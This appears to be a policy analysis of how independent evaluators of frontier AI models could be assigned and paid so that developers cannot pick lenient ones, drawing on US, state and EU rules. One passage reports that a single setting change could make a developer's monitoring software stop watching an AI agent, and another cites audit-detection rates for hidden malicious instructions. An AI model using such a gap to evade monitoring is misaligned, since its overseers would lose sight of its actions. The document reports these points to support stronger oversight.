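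Democrats also won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This could favour stricter proposals. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Act, which would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release. The government would control where the tests happen, but it would also need experts to run them. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing.

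### What the states require

Illinois's SB 315, the first state law of its kind, requires yearly audits starting in 2028. These audits resemble the federal bill's compliance audit more than its licensed assessment. The duty falls on the developer, which presumably hires and pays the auditor.

New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports but no yearly audit, so it doesn't need a rule on who picks the auditor. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including any use of outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any.

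Two other Californian proposals deal more directly with evaluators. Under Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each designation would last three years, but this term would not limit how long a body could work for any one developer. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer could use it as a defence if someone sued over harm from the model. That defence would encourage developers to submit to outside checks, but also to prefer the certifier most likely to pass them. The federal bill offers developers no such defence.

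AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, set rules of conduct for them and let people report misconduct. A register could help outsiders notice that an auditor has a poor record, but it wouldn't change who hires that auditor.

The federal bill may determine what states can do next. Its July version would bar them from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including outside auditing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the targets. Under that version, a state very probably could not have required developers to accept evaluators drawn by lot. Trahan's November revision would instead let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).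 Under the revision, a state could perhaps try an assignment rule even if Congress never adopted one.

### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

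Appendix 3.5 of the Code asks signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for serious risks, as well as running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security. The developer appoints the evaluators but may not store or analyse their test questions or the model's answers without their permission, which should make it harder for the developer to learn what is in the test.

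A developer can skip the external test if its model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or if it couldn't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered poor access or restrictive terms. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, would have to check what access and terms the developer offered to determine why the search failed.

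The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories should give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions, and publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. The developer still decides, but publishing the criteria makes it harder to quietly exclude a critic, because a rejected evaluator can compare itself with them and complain.

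Article 92 of the AI Act lets regulators, rather than the developer, choose who evaluates a model. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself when a developer's documents don't show whether it is complying with the law, or when the Office wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

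The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one under examination. This is stricter than most American rules, and it could exclude evaluators who take paid work from any developer. Some experts may come from the Commission's scientific panel of up to 60 members. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for selecting the experts.

The Commission has organised part of its technical support by specialism. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total, in six lots. Five concerned areas of risk:

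- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattack
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The sixth was for software to test AI agents. Under this arrangement, a public body picks an expert group for each danger, so the developer can't choose a lenient one. The winners may still hope for another contract, but it would come from the AI Office, not the developer.

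However, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if it has one of the two grounds, and it must first consult a board of national representatives. Developers will probably appoint the evaluators who test most models before they reach the market. The possibility of an Article 92 evaluation could still make those evaluators more careful if the Commission uses the power often enough for them to take it seriously.

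### Voluntary promises and minimum conditions

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord cannot be enforced in court. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord let OpenAI choose the assessors whose work it counted towards its commitments. A board committee, rather than the managers whose product is being tested, could oversee these choices. But the committee would still be part of the company, and its members would share the company's interest in a successful release.

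AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but doesn't determine which evaluator gets the job. If every competent evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer couldn't get easier terms by going elsewhere. That would prevent one form of evaluator shopping without a lottery. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can avoid it by finding a single credible evaluator that accepts worse conditions, and evaluators who need the work or the access have a reason to accept them.

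### Would licensed evaluators compete on leniency?

Fathom (2026), the non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market. It argues that AI develops so quickly that any test lawmakers write into a statute will soon be out of date. Lawmakers should therefore set the goal, which in this bill is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Licensed organisations would then compete to develop better ways of checking whether a developer has met it, and the government would take away the licence of any whose work proves unreliable.

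This plan has advantages over a single government inspectorate. Several organisations can try different methods, and a blind spot in one need not affect them all. Steady demand for assessments could also attract more people into the field. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but wanted further improvements.

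Competition improves a product when its buyers want a better one. The public wants accurate assessments, but developers buy them. A developer may prefer an IVO that works quickly, asks for little access and finds few problems, so IVOs may compete on those qualities, as Brundage and colleagues warned.

Fathom would reply that licensing sets a minimum standard and that revocation punishes anyone who falls below it. Gujarat is evidence against relying on this, because the regulator there had similar powers and plants still bought false reports. The FRONTIER Act's licensing is more demanding, and its IVOs would include organisations that care about safety for its own sake. But both systems let the client choose who checks it, and both depend on the regulator to discover bad work afterwards.

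Revoking a license is also hardest when there are few evaluators. The duty to retain an IVO could begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If only two or three IVOs exist by then, revoking one's license could leave several developers unable to comply with the law, so the Under Secretary might tolerate mediocre work.

Publishing the reports would reward strictness if cautious buyers favoured models that a strict IVO had passed. But a developer can also use the reports to find the IVO that raises the fewest objections.

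Congress could remove the incentive for leniency by changing only the clause under which the developer hires the IVO, while keeping the licences, the competing methods and the reports to government. An administrator like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose could choose from the licensed organisations instead, though it would have to avoid giving all the work to the few it already knew.

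## Fitting assignment rules to a small and specialised pool of AI evaluators

Any rule that stops developers from choosing their own evaluators requires several competent evaluators to be available. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most capable AI systems. The British institute had over 100 technical staff, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Most of the measures researchers have proposed to protect evaluators' independence use up some of this small supply.

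### How a small pool empties a lottery

If a developer has one favourite among *n* eligible evaluators, a lottery picks it with probability 1/*n*. Suppose, as an invented example, that 24 organisations test AI systems. A lottery among all of them would pick the favourite 4% of the time. If only six know enough virology for a particular test, the chance rises to 17%, and if only three of those can keep an unreleased model secure, it rises to 33%. If two of the three have done paid work for the developer, a strict conflict rule leaves only one evaluator, and the lottery makes no difference.

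Combining a lottery with rotation shrinks the pool further. If an evaluator must sit out a developer's next two models after testing one, a pool of four leaves two eligible evaluators for each draw. A pool of three leaves only one, so the developer can predict every evaluator in advance.

Anthropic grants evaluators three levels of access, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest, so the pool for Anthropic's most demanding outside work has one member. Because Anthropic decides who reaches that level, a lottery among top-level evaluators would leave the real choice with the developer.

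Security rules could also shrink the pool. Developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An organisation could still send different people to each company if the rule applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, five developers would need five qualified organisations before a lottery could assign one to each. METR would have had to choose between clients under an organisation-wide rule, since by October it had investigated OpenAI's agents and was looking into incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

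Listing more evaluators doesn't necessarily add any who can test independently. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. They found a similar division in joint tests by government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, and there is no record of it running a model. If a lottery selected such an institute, the organisers would also have to give it the means to do the test.

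When only one evaluator is eligible, an administrator can still randomise other things, such as the date of a visit or the internal systems that the evaluator inspects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses unannounced visits, which are normal in nuclear safeguards and food inspection. These visits make it harder for a developer to make its practices look better than they are, and they need no extra evaluators. However, the developer may need notice to vet visitors and prepare secure computers for them, so unannounced visits would work best with people it has already cleared.

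### Standard terms and personal ties

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to limit evaluator shopping. SecureBio already applies a common standard, AEF-1, with its own additions, to every assessment it conducts. But an evaluator can't settle every term by adopting a standard on its own. SecureBio is at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, where evaluators need the company's permission to publish their results.

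Standard terms would matter even more under a lottery, because developers may give unfamiliar evaluators less independence. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they get to know each other. Under those terms, replacing a familiar evaluator with a new one would weaken the evaluator's ties to the developer but give the developer a veto over the report. A lottery or rotation rule should therefore guarantee every evaluator the same publication rights before any assignments are made.

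Personal ties are harder to standardise. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. A long period could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, so they suggest letting a developer's recent employees take narrow technical roles under someone else's leadership. Many experts also own shares in AI companies and can't easily sell them while the companies are private. They say the person leading an evaluation should have no direct stake in the company, but others on the team could keep their shares if they disclose them.

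Evaluators would find it difficult to meet a limit on income from any one client. Other professions treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client may threaten its independence. An evaluator with equal income from each client would need ten clients to stay at 10%, and seven to stay below 15%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to buy evaluations. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. An evaluator could find clients outside frontier AI, but that might take its experts away from the most dangerous systems.

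No single organisation is likely to have all the expertise for a full evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead evaluator hire specialists, or that several organisations form a consortium. Using a lead evaluator could make a lottery more practical, because more organisations can coordinate an evaluation than can test a model's knowledge of virology. An administrator could choose the lead by lot and let it hire the best virologists available, even if they know the developer well. The lead would have to understand their work well enough to challenge it. Otherwise it could end up just putting its name to the specialists' conclusions, a risk Brundage and colleagues also raise. They suggest requiring leads to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

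### Who would pay, and for how many evaluations

Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the developer, including industry-wide levies, funds run by regulators, and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. They don't recommend one, but in January 2026 they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture that autumn show that the industry was still far from replacing payment by developers.

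Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a levy in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Developers would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need a record of relevant testing and good security to qualify, and would have to rotate after a set period with one company. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

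Koivula and Tlaie use spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, at which the levy would raise about $10–50 million from each. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a thorough evaluation lasting several months costs $1 million or more. If five developers paid $30 million each, the fund could buy about 150 evaluations a year. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI needs six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. At that rate, 150 evaluations a year would occupy 300 people, roughly the whole field. The fund would probably run short of evaluators before money, so it might do better to spend some of its early income on training more of them.

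The plan would weaken the renewal incentive, because developers would no longer decide which evaluators get work. But the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would provide the first money and convene the founding members. If those members also influenced the list of qualified evaluators, they could exclude strict ones before the fund chose any. Basing the levy on capital spending would also let a developer that rents its computers pay less than one that builds its own data centres.

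### What a newcomer has to learn

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and lists rotation as a protection against familiarity. These recommendations conflict when evaluators are scarce, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's internal systems, and some weaknesses are invisible without that knowledge. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, METR's employee found that changing a single setting could make the monitoring software misclassify an AI agent's activity and probably leave that activity unwatched. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

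Suppose an evaluator needs one week to learn a developer's systems. That is a third of a three-week visit, but only 8% of a 13-week one. If the developer receives four three-week visits a year and its systems don't change much, one returning evaluator spends one of the 12 weeks learning, while four different evaluators spend a total of four. Rotating after every visit therefore takes up an extra quarter of the year's evaluation time, while rotating once a year adds no learning time within the year.

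This favours long visits with occasional rotation, and replacing a team gradually. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and with staggered terms an experienced inspector can teach the new one. If an AI evaluator replaced two members of a six-person team at each visit, the other four would already know the systems. They would also pass on some of their assumptions, so the team would lose familiarity more slowly than after a complete change.

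Where there aren't enough evaluators to rotate, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues of the embedded team who don't work inside the developer should periodically review the team's findings. This costs little, and someone who has never met the developer's staff may question an explanation that the embedded team has come to accept. But these colleagues work for the same organisation as the team, so they share its interest in keeping the client. Security rules may also stop the team from taking evidence off site. The reviewers would then see the team's conclusions but not the supporting evidence, unless the developer cleared the reviewers as well.

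### Letting the developer strike a name

A developer may have a legitimate reason to reject an evaluator, such as poor security. Countries can also reject nuclear inspectors, because the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a country's consent for each inspector it designates there. But in a small pool, even one rejection can have a large effect.

Suppose four evaluators differ in leniency, measured as the number of points by which each usually overstates a model's safety. Their values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so a lottery among all four gives an unbiased result on average. If the developer strikes the harshest before the draw, the average of the remaining three is 0.5. Striking two raises it to 1.0. More generally, if the average leniency is zero and the harshest evaluator is *h* points below it, one strike adds

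*h* ÷ (*n* − 1)

points to the expected result. With ten evaluators and the same *h* of 1.5, a strike adds only 0.17 points.

An administrator could respond by striking the most lenient evaluator. This brings the average back to zero but leaves a pool of two, and it works only if the administrator knows who is lenient. A better rule would let developers object only for stated reasons, such as a security failure or a competing business, and have someone else judge the objection. The harshest evaluator may also be the most expert, because an expert finds more problems, so an unrestricted strike could remove expertise as well as strictness.

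### How long it takes to spot a lenient evaluator

Random assignment produces useful data about evaluators. If developers choose, a strict evaluator may simply have received the more dangerous models. After enough random draws, each evaluator will have tested a similar mix, so a lasting difference in average scores reflects the evaluators. The number of tests needed to detect a difference is approximately

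tests per evaluator = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in average leniency, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The number 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 tests by each of the two evaluators. A full standard deviation takes only 16, while a quarter takes about 251.

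These are large numbers for AI testing. If five developers each released four major models a year, there would be 20 tests to assign annually. Four evaluators would do five each, so each would need more than 12 years to reach 63, and by then their staff and methods would have changed substantially. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing whole systems or groups of agents instead of single models introduces many more sources of variation. More variation makes the same difference in leniency harder to detect.

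Comparing evaluators is much faster when two of them test the same model, because differences between models then cancel out. If those differences account for 80% of the variation in scores, about 13 models would be enough to detect the same half-standard-deviation gap, or 15 with the usual correction for small samples. Testing 15 models twice takes 30 tests instead of 126. Brundage and colleagues want the field to measure how often evaluators reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and these paired tests would provide the data. OpenAI's first embedded assessments won't, because each of the four evaluators has its own focus, according to thezvi.

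Averages may still hide the most important failures. An evaluator could be strict about hacking risks but lenient about biological ones, or honest except when a finding would delay a valuable launch. Comparing pairs of tests helps only if someone also looks at what each evaluator missed.

### When evaluators rely on the developer's own model

Two evaluators with different staff can still share blind spots if they use the same AI tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this overlap on a scale. An evaluator that runs the developer's own model and surrounding software scores 0, and one that uses a different company's model and tools scores 2. An evaluator that won't disclose what it uses scores at most 1, and a named human must sign the final opinion.

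Suppose, using numbers from their model, that the developer's system and every AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses come from a weakness they share. At least 9% of faults will escape everyone, however many such reviewers the evaluator adds. A single reviewer whose misses were completely unrelated to the system's would cut this to 1%. This is an ideal case, because some faults are hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

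The researchers also calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. For a malicious instruction hidden in a document, an outside firm paid by the audited company succeeds 8.9% of the time with tools from the same model family as the system, and 77.3% of the time with tools that share no trained component with it. Having a third party appoint and pay the firm raises the second figure to 85.9%. These results make the choice of tools look far more important than who appoints and pays the firm, but they depend on values the researchers chose, including how many misses the tools share with the system and how often each kind of auditor reports what it finds. Nobody has measured either of these for evaluators of frontier AI.

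Judgements about the size of a lottery pool should account for tools the evaluators share. If four eligible evaluators all use OpenAI's model to analyse OpenAI's records, drawing one of them at random doesn't remove the blind spot created by using that model. Requiring different tools would be difficult because a developer is unlikely to let anyone send confidential records to a competitor's model. The evaluator could instead run a freely downloadable model on the developer's premises. Those models are usually less capable, so human reviewers should also check a random sample of the records.

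### Combining rules

No single assignment rule removes every threat without losing expertise, so most realistic plans combine several. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Threats it reduces | Threats it leaves | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery within each risk area | Lenient selection; the renewal incentive | Familiarity, if the area has few experts | Small if the specialists are about equally good |
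| Chosen specialist plus a randomly drawn second reviewer | Part of lenient selection and the renewal incentive | The specialist's familiarity | None for the main test, but it takes up a second evaluator |
| Rotating staff within one organisation | Familiarity | Lenient selection; the renewal incentive | Some knowledge of the developer's systems |
| Random re-tests | The renewal incentive; part of lenient selection | Errors that both tests share | None for the main test, but some tests happen twice |
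| A public body assigns | Lenient selection; most of the renewal incentive | Familiarity; dependence on the public body | Depends on how well the body knows the evaluators |

A lottery within each risk area works best where there are several good specialists. If 12 evaluators divide evenly among four areas, each draw has three names, and the developer's favourite is chosen a third of the time instead of a twelfth, as in a single draw from all 12. In return, a hacking expert is never assigned to test virology. A cap on each evaluator's chance of selection, like those conferences use, could limit the loss unless one specialist is far better than the others.

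A randomly drawn second reviewer looks more suitable for an area with one outstanding specialist. Suppose a model is dangerous, and the specialist chosen by the developer would notice this 80% of the time. Because the specialist wants more work, it softens 30% of its alarming findings, so it raises the alarm only 56% of the time. A less expert reviewer with no ties to the developer notices the danger half the time and always reports it. If their misses are independent, at least one of them raises the alarm 78% of the time. An equally expert specialist with no incentive to soften findings would raise it 80% of the time, but may not exist. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same things, the benefit of adding the second is smaller.

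The second reviewer could save time by checking the specialist's records before repeating selected tests. A reviewer who couldn't design a good virology test may still notice that the specialist used too little computing power, or that its conclusion doesn't follow from its results. Both reports would need to be public, so that the developer couldn't publish only the milder one.

Rotating staff is easier with a small pool than rotating organisations, because it requires more people but not more organisations. But a small evaluator would soon run out of new staff to rotate in. If Apollo still had 15 to 20 employees, a six-person team at OpenAI would take up 30–40% of its staff, and after one complete change of team, 12 employees would have worked inside OpenAI. Staff rotation is therefore more practical for a large firm such as Accenture, although a new Accenture team would have the same commercial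 reasons to please Anthropic as the old one.

Random re-tests mainly discourage softened reports. Suppose an administrator re-tests 20% of models, the rate used in Gujarat, and a re-test exposes a softened report half the time. An evaluator that softens a report then has a 10% chance of exposure. If an exposed evaluator would lose all its clients, this is enough to deter the one with five clients in the earlier licensing example, which had a threshold of 8%. An evaluator with a single client had a threshold of 40%, so the administrator would have to re-test 80% of models to deter it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a form of re-testing to check audit quality, in which a second auditor repeats the work with equivalent access.

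Unlike a lottery, a public body can weigh an evaluator's expertise against its past ties in each case. But it can also overlook problems. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards institute regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after an outside audit had drawn attention to them, and the differences turned out to be very large. A public body that assigns evaluators should therefore also allow people it didn't assign to test models and publish their findings.

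Where the eligible pool is small, the best combination is probably a specialist for the main test, a randomly drawn second reviewer for the most dangerous models, and random re-tests for some of the others. Using a specialist would keep expertise in the main test, and comparing the paired reports would gradually show which evaluators are lenient. Where a public body or an independent fund exists, it should choose the specialist. Until one exists, the developer could still choose the specialist, provided that it had no say over the second reviewer.

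### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their evaluators, the first of which is security. An evaluator may handle a version of a model with its safeguards removed, or see information that would help someone steal the model. The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators must show they can handle such access responsibly before they receive it. If an administrator assigned a careless evaluator, someone could steal the model, which would hurt the developer and might also harm the public.

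This is a good argument for strict entry requirements, but a weaker one for letting the developer choose among evaluators who meet them. An administrator could check security before admitting anyone to the pool. Evaluators could also work on the developer's premises and computers, with limits on what they take away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that with strict enough rules on later employment, evaluators could be less likely to pass secrets to a rival than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join one.

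Speed is a harder problem. A familiar evaluator can start at once, while a newly drawn one needs a contract, background checks and time to learn the systems. Announcing the draw months earlier would leave time for this but also let the developer prepare for that evaluator's tests. The developer could instead vet several evaluators and agree contracts with them in advance, then learn which one will do the test only when the model is ready. Contract templates would reduce the work, but preparing several evaluators would still cost more than preparing one.

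Developers' knowledge of their own systems also helps them choose evaluators well, which matters because evaluators' methods vary in quality, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But a developer could share most of this knowledge without choosing the evaluator. It could tell an administrator what expertise the test requires and let evaluators comment on that description.

The most persuasive argument concerns trust. According to UA.News, Anthropic gave METR company laptops and office space, encouraged its employees to speak to METR's researchers as they would to colleagues, and gave up the right to block publication. It may have offered this much access because it knew and trusted METR. A developer that had to accept an evaluator it didn't know might provide only what the rules required, and its employees might say as little as possible.

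Developers don't always give generous access to the evaluators they choose, however. OpenAI chose all four of its embedded evaluators and still gave them less access than it had promised. Anthropic could add a randomly drawn reviewer without ending its relationship with METR. METR could keep its deeper access, and the reviewer could examine the evidence behind METR's main conclusions. The reviewer would need the same version of the model and the same records, because otherwise any difference between the two reports might come from unequal access rather than from the evaluators themselves.
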